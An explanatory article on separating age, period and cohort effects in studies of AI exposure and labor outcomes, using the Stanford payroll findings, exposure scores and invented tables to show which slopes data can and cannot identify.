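# Separating age, period and cohort effects in studies of AI exposure and adaptation

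## Age, career stage and generation in the debate about AI and work

Age–period–cohort analysis is a family of methods for working out whether groups of people differ because of their age, the year of observation, or when they were born. Epidemiologists, demographers and sociologists have long used it to study subjects such as mortality, voting and marriage. Since 2025 the same question has come up in the debate about AI and work, where some people say that AI will hurt young workers most and others say that a generation raised with AI will adapt to it best.

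Much of the debate about age, AI and work goes back to *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP that run to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, roughly those where AI could take on much of the work, was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. The economists present this as a description and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

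News coverage describes these workers by age, career stage or generation. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* applies the number to young people. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, which carries an Ars Technica report on the same edition of the study, applies it to entry-level jobs. The first edition came out a year earlier, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, wrote that it fitted a "labor-market earthquake headed for Gen Z", the generation born from the later 1990s on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, uses all three descriptions in one article about newer figures from the same payroll project: "Gen Z women" in the headline, "young women" in the opening line, and later the newest employees on a team, "regardless of who they are".

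The paper allows for this. It groups workers by age but labels the groups by career stage, calling those aged 22–25 "Early Career 1" and those aged 35–40 "Mid-Career 1". Its preferred explanation also concerns experience. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI reproduces textbook knowledge well but has more trouble with what people learn through practice.

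Each reading implies a different future. If the number reflects youth, today's 23-year-olds will outgrow the problem, and the next 23-year-olds will face it. If the number reflects inexperience, newcomers of any age face the problem. If it reflects a generation, the problem may still affect people born around 2000 when they are in their forties.

### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a difference in an outcome that comes with being a given age, whatever the year of birth. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) uses body weight as an example. For biological reasons, the risk of obesity tends to rise gradually as people get older, whether they were born in 1950 or 1980.

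A period effect is a change at a particular time that affects people of all ages. A financial crash, for example, can make healthier food unaffordable for many households, young and old.

A birth cohort is a group of people born in the same year or span of years, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference between such groups. Suppose children learn better eating habits at school than their parents did, and keep them for life. The country's diet then improves over the decades as younger cohorts replace older ones, even if no individual changes what they eat.

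Bell cautions that age, year and birth year do not explain anything by themselves. Death rates rose in the early 1940s because of a war, not because of the dates themselves. One event can also have several kinds of effect. A war raises mortality while it lasts, mostly among young men, which is a combined effect of age and period (and sex). It can also affect the people who grew up during it for the rest of their lives, which is a cohort effect. The same could be true of the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. If it changed employment for everyone by the same amount, it had a period effect. If it changed employment only for people in their early twenties, its effect depended on age and period together. If the people who were in their early twenties then never catch up, there is also a cohort effect.

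Generations such as Gen Z or the Millennials are broad birth cohorts with popular names and no fixed boundaries. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* counts people born in 1997 or later as Gen Z. Bell gives 1995 to 2012 and notes that there is often little reason for the particular start and end points. According to Pew, a typical generation spans 15 to 18 years, and the center has cut back its use of the labels partly because they cover so many years. By comparison, workers aged 22–25 cover only four birth years.

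Some surveys define a generation by age. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports a survey of white-collar workers by the consultancy Seramount, which counted workers aged 29 and younger as Gen Z. In 2026 that rule covers nearly the same people as a 1997 birth-year cut-off. In 2030 it would exclude everyone born before 2001, so the survey's "Gen Z" is an age band, a fixed range of ages whose members change each year.

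### Career stage and entry class

Career stage is how far someone is into working life. Researchers can measure it by years since starting work, job seniority or tenure (time with the present employer), but not by age. An entry class is everyone who started work in the same year, whatever their age.

An entry class is also a cohort in the wide sense. The encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* defines a cohort by any significant event that its members went through in the same interval, which can be a first job as well as a birth. In practice, as the companion article *Cohort Change* notes, questions about cohorts are mostly about birth cohorts, and a speaker who means another kind can be misunderstood. Gizmodo's *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds* quotes John McCarthy, who studies labor at Cornell University and fears that "those graduating during the early AI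 transition" may become a lost generation. His "generation" is closer to an entry class than to a birth cohort, because it includes a 40-year-old who finished a degree in 2024 but not a 22-year-old who had been working since leaving school.

Age, career stage and generation are closely linked for most people, since most people of 22–25 are near the start of their working lives. A career change separates career stage from the other two. Suppose a woman born in 1989 taught in a school for twelve years and then, in 2024, at 35, took her first job as a software developer. A 22-year-old man joined the same team on the same day, straight from university. They have the same tenure, junior rank and year of entry into software, but she is 13 years older and, by the usual labels, a Millennial, while he belongs to Gen Z. Both are at risk if AI takes over the small, well-specified tasks that teams give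 to newcomers, but only she is at risk if employers come to believe that people over thirty are slow to learn new tools.

Grouped by age, she would fall in the payroll paper's "Mid-Career 1" band in her first month as a developer. A study that used career stage would still have to choose when her career began. She has twelve years of experience if the count starts with her first job of any kind, and none if it starts with her first job in software.

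### Exposure scores

An AI exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or is being used to do. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the most widely used one. It is based on O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks, and the version used had 19,265 of them. For each task, human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time needed, at the same quality. A task was labelled E1 if a chatbot alone would achieve this, E2 if it would also take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would. The main score, known as beta, counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as one half and an E0 task as 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much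 as supplemental ones.

An invented occupation with two core tasks, one rated E1 and one E2, and one supplemental task rated E0 has a beta of (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.6. The half point for E2 is a judgement about how much credit to give to software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues also publish a lower limit, which gives E2 no credit, and an upper limit, which gives it full credit. The invented occupation would score 0.4 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, argue that the right weight cannot be determined from data.

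Beta has limits, which its makers acknowledge. It does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. It describes what is feasible, and as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) puts it, the score "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". The raters also had in mind the chatbots of early 2023, before GPT-4 was part of ChatGPT, but economists were still using the scores in 2026. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose validity as the technology changes.

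Another kind of score is based on what people do with AI. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which draws on conversations with its model Claude and traffic from software that runs on Claude. A task counts if it appears often enough in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as feasible. Use gets full weight when a person hands the whole task to the model and half weight when the person works with it. Anthropic then averages the results across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each task takes.

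Beta and observed exposure can differ for the same task. Authorizing drug refills has the top beta rating, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Laws, company software or habit may prevent this use, or people may use another company's product, which would not appear in Claude's records. Observed exposure is also not an independent check on beta. Mouchel and colleagues point out that its feasibility condition keeps any task rated E0 in 2023 at zero, however much people use Claude for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use beta to sort occupations in their main charts, and Claude usage data to separate occupations where AI mostly substitutes for workers from those where it mostly assists them.

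All these scores are assigned to occupations, so a 23-year-old and a 53-year-old accountant have the same exposure. Young and old workers differ in exposure only to the extent that they hold different jobs. If employment changes differently for young and old workers in the same occupation, something other than the score must explain it. Researchers usually compare exposure gaps across ages. An exposure gap is the outcome in highly exposed occupations minus the outcome in less exposed ones, for people of the same age in the same year.

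Adaptation, by contrast, is how workers respond to AI, including whether they use it, learn it, gain from it or move to other work. The Seramount survey question about whether workers wanted to build AI skills was about adaptation. A translator who takes on twice the work with AI drafts is highly exposed and adapts well, while a person in a barely exposed job may use AI every evening for a side business. So the claims that AI will hurt the young most and that the young will adapt best could both be true or both be false, and evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

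### Reading a table of ages by years

Data on age and time fit into a table with ages as rows and calendar years as columns. In a real study, each cell would hold an outcome, such as the number of people of that age who were working that year. In this example, each cell holds the birth year of the people in it.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
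| 23 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| 24 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 25 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
| 26 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |

Reading along a row of the table keeps age fixed, while the calendar year and the year of birth both get later with each step to the right. Pew Research Center makes this kind of comparison with 25-year-olds in 1980, 2000 and 2020, who are a Baby Boomer, a member of Generation X and a Millennial, respectively. The payroll figure for ages 22–25 combines four rows, and the people in it change over time. In the table, this age band covers birth years 1997 to 2000 in 2022 and 2001 to 2004 in 2026. The table shows no overlap between the two groups, but the groups in November 2022 and June 2026 share a few months of births, because the band is four years wide and only a little over three and a half years passed.

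Everyone in a single survey answers in the same year, so respondents who are a year older were also born a year earlier. Such a survey can show that people in their twenties think differently about AI from people in their fifties, but not whether today's twenty-somethings will still hold those views in thirty years.

Each diagonal, running from upper left to lower right, follows one birth cohort as age and calendar year increase together. The diagonal that starts with 22-year-olds in 2022 passes through 23-year-olds in 2023 and 24-year-olds in 2024, all born in 2000. A study that follows people born in one year over time collects data along one diagonal.

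Each direction through the table holds one thing constant and moves the other two in step. The reason is the subtraction that filled in the cells, the APC identity:

age = period − birth year

Someone who was 50 in 2016 was born in 1965 or 1966. The demographer Smith (2020) writes in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* that, in a strong statistical sense, "there are only two pieces of information, not three". Yet age, period and cohort can each have a separate effect. In Smith's example, taken from older work on American party loyalty, a voter in 1964 might lean towards the Democrats because she came of age during the New Deal, towards the Republicans because middle age had made her more conservative, and back towards the Democrats because of the mood of that year. Any two of her age, birth year and interview date effectively determine the third, so data alone cannot separate the linear parts of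 the three effects.

Career stage, measured as years since entry, equals the year of observation minus the year of entry, just as age equals the year of observation minus the year of birth. If everyone starts work at 22, career stage is always age minus 22 and adds no information beyond age. It adds information only when people start at different ages, as when a teacher becomes a developer at 35.

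## Stating a generational claim so that evidence could contradict it

Evidence can contradict a claim about a generation only if the claim refers to a quantity, such as a group's employment rate minus the rate it would have had under other conditions. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify whose outcome it concerns, whom to compare them with, and what would have had to be different for the gap to disappear.

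Claims about whole generations are usually vaguer than the prediction Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in May 2025. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount, he said that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The forecast comes close to being testable because it has a number and a deadline, but the word "could" leaves room for almost any result. It also counts jobs, so it leaves open whether the people who would have held them find other work.

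### Three claims as quantities

In *OK, Zoomer*, a New Republic article, Parramore and Quart (2026) call Gen Z the first "human surplus generation". A month later, in the Marketplace interview *Why the job hunt feels particularly painful for Gen Z* (2026), Quart explained the phrase by describing people aged 18 to 29 who face job interviews with AI bots and miss out on the training that Gen X and Millennials got from human colleagues. The claim about training could be tested by comparing the share of new workers under 30 who received training from a senior colleague in 2026 with the same share in, say, 1995 and 2010, when the older generations were that age. If the shares were about equal, the claim would be wrong. If 45-year-old newcomers had lost this training too, the problem would be real but not specific to one generation.

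"Surplus" also suggests a lasting effect. To test for one, a study would have to use an outcome something like the number of years that people born around 2000 have worked by age 40, compared with the number they would have worked if employers had not turned to AI. Nobody can measure that outcome before 2040.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, made a narrower claim in October 2026. *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports that she worries most about young people entering the labor market, because the routine jobs in which they would normally start may disappear, and that she doubts any of them wants a lifelong career as a barista. A graduate who serves coffee counts as employed, so an employment rate would not capture the harm she describes. A better quantity is the share of people starting work in 2026 who hold a skilled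 job five years later, minus the share who would have held one if employers had kept filling routine junior posts at the earlier rate.

Nobody can observe that second share, so researchers need a stand-in, often an earlier entry class. Fore's article reports that 74.4% of Singapore's university graduates found full-time positions in 2025, down from 79.4% in 2024. A weaker economy could produce a drop of five points as well as AI could, and both classes graduated after ChatGPT came out. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, also said that graduates who wait a year then compete with the next class. If so, some of the harm spreads to that class, and comparing the two understates it.

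On the optimistic side, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made three different claims in July and August 2025. *Stanford dropout Sam Altman says college is 'not working great'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he said in July that people who grow up with a new technology are "always fluent" in it, and that he worried about 50-year-olds who have to relearn how to work. In August he said that "Young people are the best at adapting to this", and Gizmodo quoted him contrasting a 22-year-old with a 62-year-old who does not want to retrain. He also said that if he were graduating now he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) applies that remark to a generation in its headline.

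The July claim depends on how old people were when the technology arrived. Someone who is 22 in 2026 was about 18 when ChatGPT came out, so most of Gen Z did not grow up with it. A child who was 10 at the time will turn 22 in 2034, and only then can researchers start to compare how such people do at work with how people who first encountered AI at 50 do. The remark about the 62-year-old concerns age, and researchers could test it now. Among people who lose jobs in exposed occupations, they could compare the share of 22-year-olds in equally good work a year later with the share of 62-year-olds. The remark about graduating compares one entry class with every earlier one.

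### Four rival readings

These claims rest on four different explanations of why some people do better or worse:

- Young age. The cause is being young, in any year and with any amount of experience. Young people may learn new tools faster, for instance, or employers may trust them less.
- Early career stage. The cause is inexperience, at any age.
- Birth cohort. The cause is something that people born in certain years share for life, such as having met AI at school.
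- Entry class. The cause is the year in which people started work. A first job in a bad year may hold people back for a long time, whatever their age.

The Stanford payroll finding fits all of them, and the readings give different predictions only for other people and later years.

The table below shows these predictions for a claim that AI does harm. "Behind" means less likely to hold a job in an exposed occupation than the same person would have been without AI. Today's 22-year-old, born in 2004, and the 35-year-old beginner both start work in 2026.

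| Reading | Who is behind | A 22-year-old starting in 2030 | Today's 22-year-old, at 26 | A 35-year-old beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young age | People aged 22–25 | Behind | Caught up | Never behind |
| Early career stage | People with less than four years of work | Behind | Caught up | Behind in 2026, caught up by 2030 |
| Birth cohort | People born 2001–2004 | Not behind | Still behind | Never behind |
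| Entry class | People who started work in 2023–2026 | Not behind | Still behind | Behind in 2026, still behind in 2030 |

If the claim is that young people gain from AI, they should be ahead rather than behind. Only late beginners, such as a teacher who becomes a developer at 35, make it possible to separate age from career stage, or birth cohort from entry class. Late beginners are fairly rare, so a study that leaves them out, or groups them with experienced workers of the same age, loses the evidence it most needs.

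The predictions also assume that AI does about as much harm in 2030 as in 2026. If it takes over far more work by then, people of all ages may be behind, and struggling 22-year-olds in 2030 would not refute the birth-cohort reading. A finding that 26-year-olds in 2030 were no further behind than people a few years older or younger would count against it.

A wide generation label makes the claim harder to contradict. If the claim covers all of Gen Z, and Gen Z includes birth years through 2012, then 22-year-olds in 2030 are still Gen Z. The birth-cohort and age explanations would therefore predict the same thing for 22-year-olds until 2035, when people born in 2013 start to reach that age.

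*Who's more vulnerable?*, a study of workers in the Middle East and North Africa during COVID-19, suggests such a test. Generation Alpha, which comes after Gen Z, will start work around 2030. If its members then resemble today's Gen Z workers, the difference between Gen Z and older workers came from age. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because workplaces will have changed for everyone by then.

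### What "adapts better" can mean

Adapting better to AI can mean using it more, gaining more from it, or recovering faster after losing a job to it. Researchers would measure use in hours or tasks. They would measure gains by changes in output, quality or pay, and recovery by months without work or by the next job's pay as a share of former pay.

Suppose a 24-year-old copywriter uses AI every day and his 58-year-old colleague uses it once a week. She may gain more from it, because she can spot a bad draft quickly. If their employer then closes the department, he may find work within two months, while she looks for a year and retires. He does better on use and recovery, but she does better on gain. Because she retired, she would also be missing from figures on how long people took to find a new job, so older workers would seem to recover faster than they do. He also has less pay to recover,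 because he earned less.

Surveys already show a gap between using AI and benefiting from it. In the Seramount survey that Lin reports, Gen Z workers used AI at nearly the same rate as baby boomers but were less likely to say that it made them more efficient. The World Economic Forum's *The next AI divide is between learning and earning* (2026) warns that young people's skill with AI does not automatically bring them jobs or income. Altman's remark about the 62-year-old is about retraining, so it belongs with recovery, which neither result measures.

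### The criticism of generation labels

Many researchers doubt that generations are useful groups to make such claims about. *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (National Academies, 2020) reviews the research on generations at work. Most of the studies used convenience samples surveyed at a single point in time, so they could not separate generation from age. Others compared young people in different decades, so they could not separate generational differences from changes across society. A few combined surveys of many ages over many years, and found strong period effects but little evidence that generations differ in what they value at work. Even these studies needed assumptions to separate generation effects from period effects.

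The committee also found no evidence that a new technology changes one cohort more than it changes society as a whole. It gave the example of smartphones. Today's young adults are more likely to have a cellphone than young adults were 20 years earlier, but so are adults of every age. This finding is directly relevant to Altman's claim about people who grow up with AI.

The review mainly covered values and attitudes, though, whereas claims about AI are mostly about jobs and pay. The committee thought that people trying to enter the workforce during the pandemic might suffer long-term damage to their careers and earnings, depending on their occupation. Its findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Gen Z has its own attitude to AI, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a bad start to working life holds people back.

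*How Do Employers Span the Generations?* (Rudolph, 2020) makes a similar argument for employers and answers ten common questions about generations, some of which rest on myths. The sociologist Philip Cohen organised an open letter asking Pew Research Center to stop using generation labels. In 2023 Pew announced that it would compare generations only at similar stages of life, using data collected in comparable ways over decades. This ruled out most of its older surveys, because it had moved from telephone to online polling and people answer many questions differently online. Pew also suggested grouping people by their age at an important event, such as the Great Recession or the invention of the iPhone. For AI, that could mean their age in November 2022.

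Cox (2023), in *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?*, defends the labels. More than 330 sociologists and demographers had signed Cohen's letter criticizing them, but Cox argues that the critics offer no realistic replacement, since grouping people by decade of birth is just as arbitrary. Without a shared standard, researchers would choose different birth years and their results would be harder to compare. He also expects AI to deepen the division between people born before it and people who have never lived without it. The argument for a shared standard is good for surveys that cover many subjects but weaker for a study of AI, where the arrival of ChatGPT gives a reason to choose particular birth years and the usual cut-off of 1997 has no special meaning.

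### Ryder's case for cohorts

The academic case for studying cohorts, which does not depend on labels, goes back to a 1965 essay by the demographer Norman Ryder, *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*. Old people die and new people take their place, which Ryder called demographic metabolism. As in the example of eating habits, this can change a society even if none of its members changes. According to *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023), Ryder also argued that people change most when they are young and less after early adulthood, so events affect the young most.

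Ryder treated a cohort as a category that stands for shared experience, much like a social class, whose members need not think of themselves as a group. This answers the common complaint that many people don't identify with the generation they are assigned to. Pew Research Center found in 2015, for example, that only 40% of the adults it classed as Millennials considered themselves Millennials. That is a problem for a claim about identity, but members of a cohort can share the effects of a recession whether or not they identify with it.

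Smith describes a study that applies Ryder's idea. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920. The longer a woman had lived without that right, the less likely she was to vote for the rest of her life, compared with men of her generation. Women who were too young in 1920 to have noticed the ban, or who were born later, voted as often as men. The data came from elections between 1952 and 1988.

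The study had a dated event, a reason why age at the time should matter, a comparison group and a graded prediction that could have failed. Altman's July claim could take the same form. The prediction would be that the younger people were in November 2022, the better they will do in exposed occupations in 2050, compared with people of the same age in other work. There would be no further gain among those too young to remember life without AI.

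### Cohort effects as changes in the age pattern

The standard statistical model treats a cohort effect differently from the way Ryder did. It adds up separate parts:

outcome = average + age effect + period effect + cohort effect

The cohort effect here is a fixed amount that people born in a given year carry with them at every age. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, consider this definition a conceptual mistake. They follow Ryder's premise that cohorts come to differ only when a change affects people of different ages differently. A cohort effect is then, by definition, an age pattern that changes over time, which statisticians call an interaction between age and period. The APC identity also makes it impossible to vary birth cohort while holding age and year fixed.

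Algebra gives the same result for any curved cohort pattern. If the cohort effect includes the square of the birth year, then, since birth year = period − age, it includes

(period − age)² = period² − 2 × period × age + age²

and the middle term multiplies age by period.

In an invented example, 60% of 22-year-olds and 70% of 26-year-olds trained for exposed jobs have one in 2022. In 2026 the figures are 50% and 70%. The gap between the ages has grown from 10 to 20 percentage points, so the age pattern has changed, and people born in 2004 are 10 points behind those who were 22 in 2022. If 70% of them have such jobs in 2030, when they are 26, they have caught up, and Ryder, who required lasting consequences, would see no cohort effect. If the figure is 60%, they are still 10 points behind, and if it is 50%, they have fallen 20 points behind. A fixed cohort effect can describe only the 60%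 case, but the interaction model that Luo and Hodges propose allows for all three.

Their objection is weaker when the event happened long ago. In the voting study, the event of 1920 affected women differently by age, but by 1952 the differences between cohorts had settled, so a fixed amount for each cohort may summarise them well. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and nobody knows whether its effects on today's young workers will fade, persist or grow.

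Ryder thought that separating the contributions of age, period and cohort was "a question without an answer". Fosse and Winship recommend first describing how each cohort's outcomes change as it gets older, which requires no outside assumptions, and only then trying to separate the three effects, using assumptions that the researcher states and defends.

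## Why the data cannot separate the three slopes

Nine numbers are enough to show why Ryder thought the question had no answer. Suppose a survey records, every four years, the share of job seekers who find work within three months. In 2022, 60% of 22-year-olds looking for jobs in less exposed occupations succeed, compared with 48% of those looking in highly exposed ones, so the exposure gap at that age is −12 percentage points. The table gives the gap at three ages in each of three survey years. All the figures are invented, including those for 2030.

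| Age | 2022 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −12 | −14 | −16 |
| 26 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| 30 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The pattern is easier to handle in steps of four years. Let i be the age step (0 at age 22, 1 at 26, 2 at 30) and j the year step (0 in 2022, 1 in 2026, 2 in 2030). Let k be the cohort step, which runs from 0 for people born in 1992 to 4 for people born in 2008. The APC identity becomes

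k = j − i + 2

and every cell of the table follows one formula:

gap = −12 + 6i − 2j

The gap changes by +6 points with each step of age and by −2 points with each step of time. These numbers are slopes, the straight-line parts of the age and period patterns. The formula has no k term, so its cohort slope is zero.

### Three stories about the same table

Read as an explanation, the formula means that people in exposed occupations catch up by 6 points for every four years they get older, that conditions there worsen by 2 points every four years for people of all ages, and that birth year makes no difference. Two other explanations fit the data just as well, one with the age slope set to zero and the other with the period slope set to zero.

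| Story | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort slope | 6 | −2 | 0 | −12 |
| No period slope | 4 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| No age slope | 0 | 4 | −6 | 0 |

For 26-year-olds in 2026, i = 1, j = 1 and k = 2. The no-cohort story gives −12 + 6 − 2 = −8, the no-period story gives −8 + 4 − (2 × 2) = −8, and the no-age story gives 0 + 4 − (6 × 2) = −8. The three stories also match in each of the other eight cells.

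The stories predict different futures for someone who is 22 in 2026. If there is no cohort slope, most of her trouble comes from being young and will ease as she gets older, although a slow decline in exposed occupations will offset some of the gain. If there is no period slope, she still gains as she gets older, but she will always be 2 points behind where people born four years earlier were at the same age. If there is no age slope, getting older does not help her, and a 30-year-old does better than she does only because he was born in 1996. Each cohort starts 6 points behind the one born four years earlier and never catches up, while exposed jobs become easier for everyone to get.

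### Why there is always another story

Because k = j − i + 2, the expression i − j + k − 2 equals zero in every cell. Anyone can multiply it by any number t and add the result to the formula without changing a single entry:

gap = −12 + 6i − 2j + t(i − j + k − 2)

gap = (−12 − 2t) + (6 + t)i + (−2 − t)j + tk

So we can add t to the age and cohort slopes, subtract t from the period slope, and lower the constant by 2t without changing the fit. Setting t = 0 gives the no-cohort story, t = −2 the no-period story and t = −6 the no-age story. With t = 1.5 the age, period and cohort slopes are 7.5, −3.5 and 1.5, and the fit is still perfect. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) gives the same rule for tables of any size.

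The rule also covers every straight-line story that fits. Suppose the constant is c and the age, period and cohort slopes are α, π and γ. Replacing k with j − i + 2 gives

gap = (c + 2γ) + (α − γ)i + (π + γ)j

To match the table, α − γ must equal 6, π + γ must equal −2, and c + 2γ must equal −12. These are three equations in four unknowns, so a researcher can pick any cohort slope γ and solve for the other three numbers.

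The constant is only a matter of where the steps are counted from. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, counts them from the middle of the table instead of from a corner. The age step minus the period step plus the cohort step is then exactly zero, and the constant in every story is the middle cell, −8.

Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example from American politics. Suppose that people become 1 percentage point more likely to be Democrats each calendar year and 1 point more likely to be Republicans with each year of age, and that each birth cohort is 1 point more Republican than the one born a year earlier. The three trends cancel, so no survey would detect them. Gelman argues that hardly anyone would believe this, because it makes little political sense for differences between cohorts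 to exactly offset a national trend. He therefore thinks that some constraints on the possible answers are more reasonable than others.

The no-age story looks a little like this, since it combines a steady improvement for everyone with a larger decline from each cohort to the next. It is reasonable to doubt that story because of what we know about labor markets, but the table gives no reason to doubt it, and economists know much less about AI than political scientists knew about party loyalty in 2008. Some statistical estimators also select one of the stories, using rules unrelated to AI or jobs.

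### Why more data of the same kind do not help

A larger survey would measure each cell more precisely, but all three stories would still match the data. With ten million respondents, the estimated gap for 26-year-olds in 2026 might go from −8, give or take 3, to −8.00. Measuring age more finely does not help either, because age in days is still the survey date minus the date of birth.

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, show the problem in a table of the same size, with three ages, three years and five birth cohorts. If every age, year and cohort has its own effect, measured against a reference group, the model has nine unknowns: a constant, two age effects, two period effects and four cohort effects. The nine cells give nine equations, but one of the nine columns in those equations is a combination of the others, so infinitely many solutions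 fit equally well. New respondents add rows, and new years add both rows and columns, but one column is still redundant.

Suppose the survey continues to 2034 and the trends stay linear. The new column will be −18, −12 and −6 for ages 22, 26 and 30. The 22-year-olds were born in 2012, so k = 5. All three stories give −18 for them: −12 − (2 × 3) in the no-cohort story, −8 − (2 × 5) in the no-period story, and (4 × 3) − (6 × 5) in the no-age story.

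Fosse and Winship explain why following the same people over time does not separate the three slopes. When a study follows one cohort, its members get older as the years pass, so the measured "age" slope is the age slope plus the period slope. A single survey of all ages instead measures the age slope minus the cohort slope.

The same arithmetic problem arises in research unrelated to age. In *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, Okubo (2026) studies how answering a survey repeatedly changes people's answers. In a yearly survey, the number of times someone has taken part equals the current year minus the year they joined, plus one. Okubo proves that no finite set of observations can separate the linear part of this effect from the trends across calendar years and groups that joined at different times.

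He also finds a partial exception. The Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Because of the gap, the number of interviews does not rise in step with the calendar, and under certain conditions the data can distinguish an effect that grows with each interview from one that grows with each month. Age has no such exception because it rises without a break, but people do stop work and come back, which is one reason career stage can differ from age.

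### The forecasts agree, the advice does not

The three stories also give the same forecast, as the 2034 column shows. Fosse and Winship note that whenever a forecaster extends every trend in a straight line, the prediction does not depend on which set of slopes they chose. A government that only wants to know how many 22-year-olds will need help finding work in 2034 can therefore extend the trends this way without separating the slopes.

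The three stories differ on what would happen if one of the causes changed. Suppose that whatever drives the calendar trend stops in 2026, perhaps because employers have finished reorganising around AI, while the age and cohort patterns continue. In the no-cohort story, the gap for 22-year-olds in 2030 would be −14 instead of −16. In the no-period story it would still be −16, because there is no calendar trend to stop. In the no-age story it would be −20, because a trend that had been helping everyone would have ended. The same table is therefore consistent with the spread of AI harming young job-seekers, not affecting them, or helping them.

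### What the data do identify

Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the kind in hand would determine its value. The separate slopes are not identified, but three combinations of them are:

- Change within a cohort. People born in 2000 go from −12 at age 22 to −8 at 26 and −4 at 30, a gain of 4 points per step. This is the age slope plus the period slope: 6 − 2, 4 + 0 or 0 + 4.
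- Change at a fixed age. The gap for 22-year-olds goes from −12 to −14 to −16, a loss of 2 points per step. This is the period slope plus the cohort slope: −2 + 0, 0 − 2 or 4 − 6.
- Difference between ages in one year. In 2026 the gap narrows by 6 points for each step up in age. This is the age slope minus the cohort slope: 6 − 0, 4 + 2 or 0 + 6.

Any two of these numbers determine the third, since 4 − (−2) = 6. We can also use them to answer some practical questions without knowing the reasons for the changes. People who were 22 in 2026 can expect a narrower gap at 26, and the next group of 22-year-olds can expect a wider gap than the 2026 group had at 22.

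*Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) shows how researchers can report such results. It combines three national surveys from 2011 to 2022 and separates the within-cohort and fixed-age slopes, which the data determine, from the individual age, period and cohort slopes, which they do not. It then adds assumptions, such as that exclusion rises with age, to narrow the range of possible answers.

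The combinations of slopes that the data do identify rule out some explanations. In the invented table, the age slope is always 6 points higher than the cohort slope, which rules out the explanation that later-born people do better and ageing makes things worse. The three slopes also cannot all be positive or all be negative. Fosse and Winship show that in general the data leave between two and four of the eight possible combinations of plus and minus signs, and this table leaves four. Narrowing the slopes further takes assumptions from outside the table, and weak assumptions give bounds instead of a single answer.

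### Why bends are different from slopes

Real patterns are rarely straight. The simplest measure of curvature, or departure from a straight line, is a second difference, which is the change over one step minus the change over the step before. If a gap goes from −4 to −6 to −16, the changes are −2 and −10, and the second difference is −8. Adding a slope of t turns the changes into −2 + t and −10 + t, but the second difference is still −8. The choice of story changes only the slopes, so it doesn't affect the second difference.

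That alone does not show whether a bend belongs to age, period or cohort. Like slopes, bends are mixed in the table. But they mix in a different way. Reading down a column, age rises while birth year falls, so the two slopes work against each other and the column measures age minus cohort. A bend is the same read forwards or backwards, because −4, −6, −16 and −16, −6, −4 both have a second difference of −8. For bends, therefore, all the signs are plus:

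- down a column: age bend + cohort bend
- along a row: period bend + cohort bend
- along a diagonal: age bend + period bend

These equations have a single solution. The corresponding equations for slopes do not, because each of them follows from the other two.

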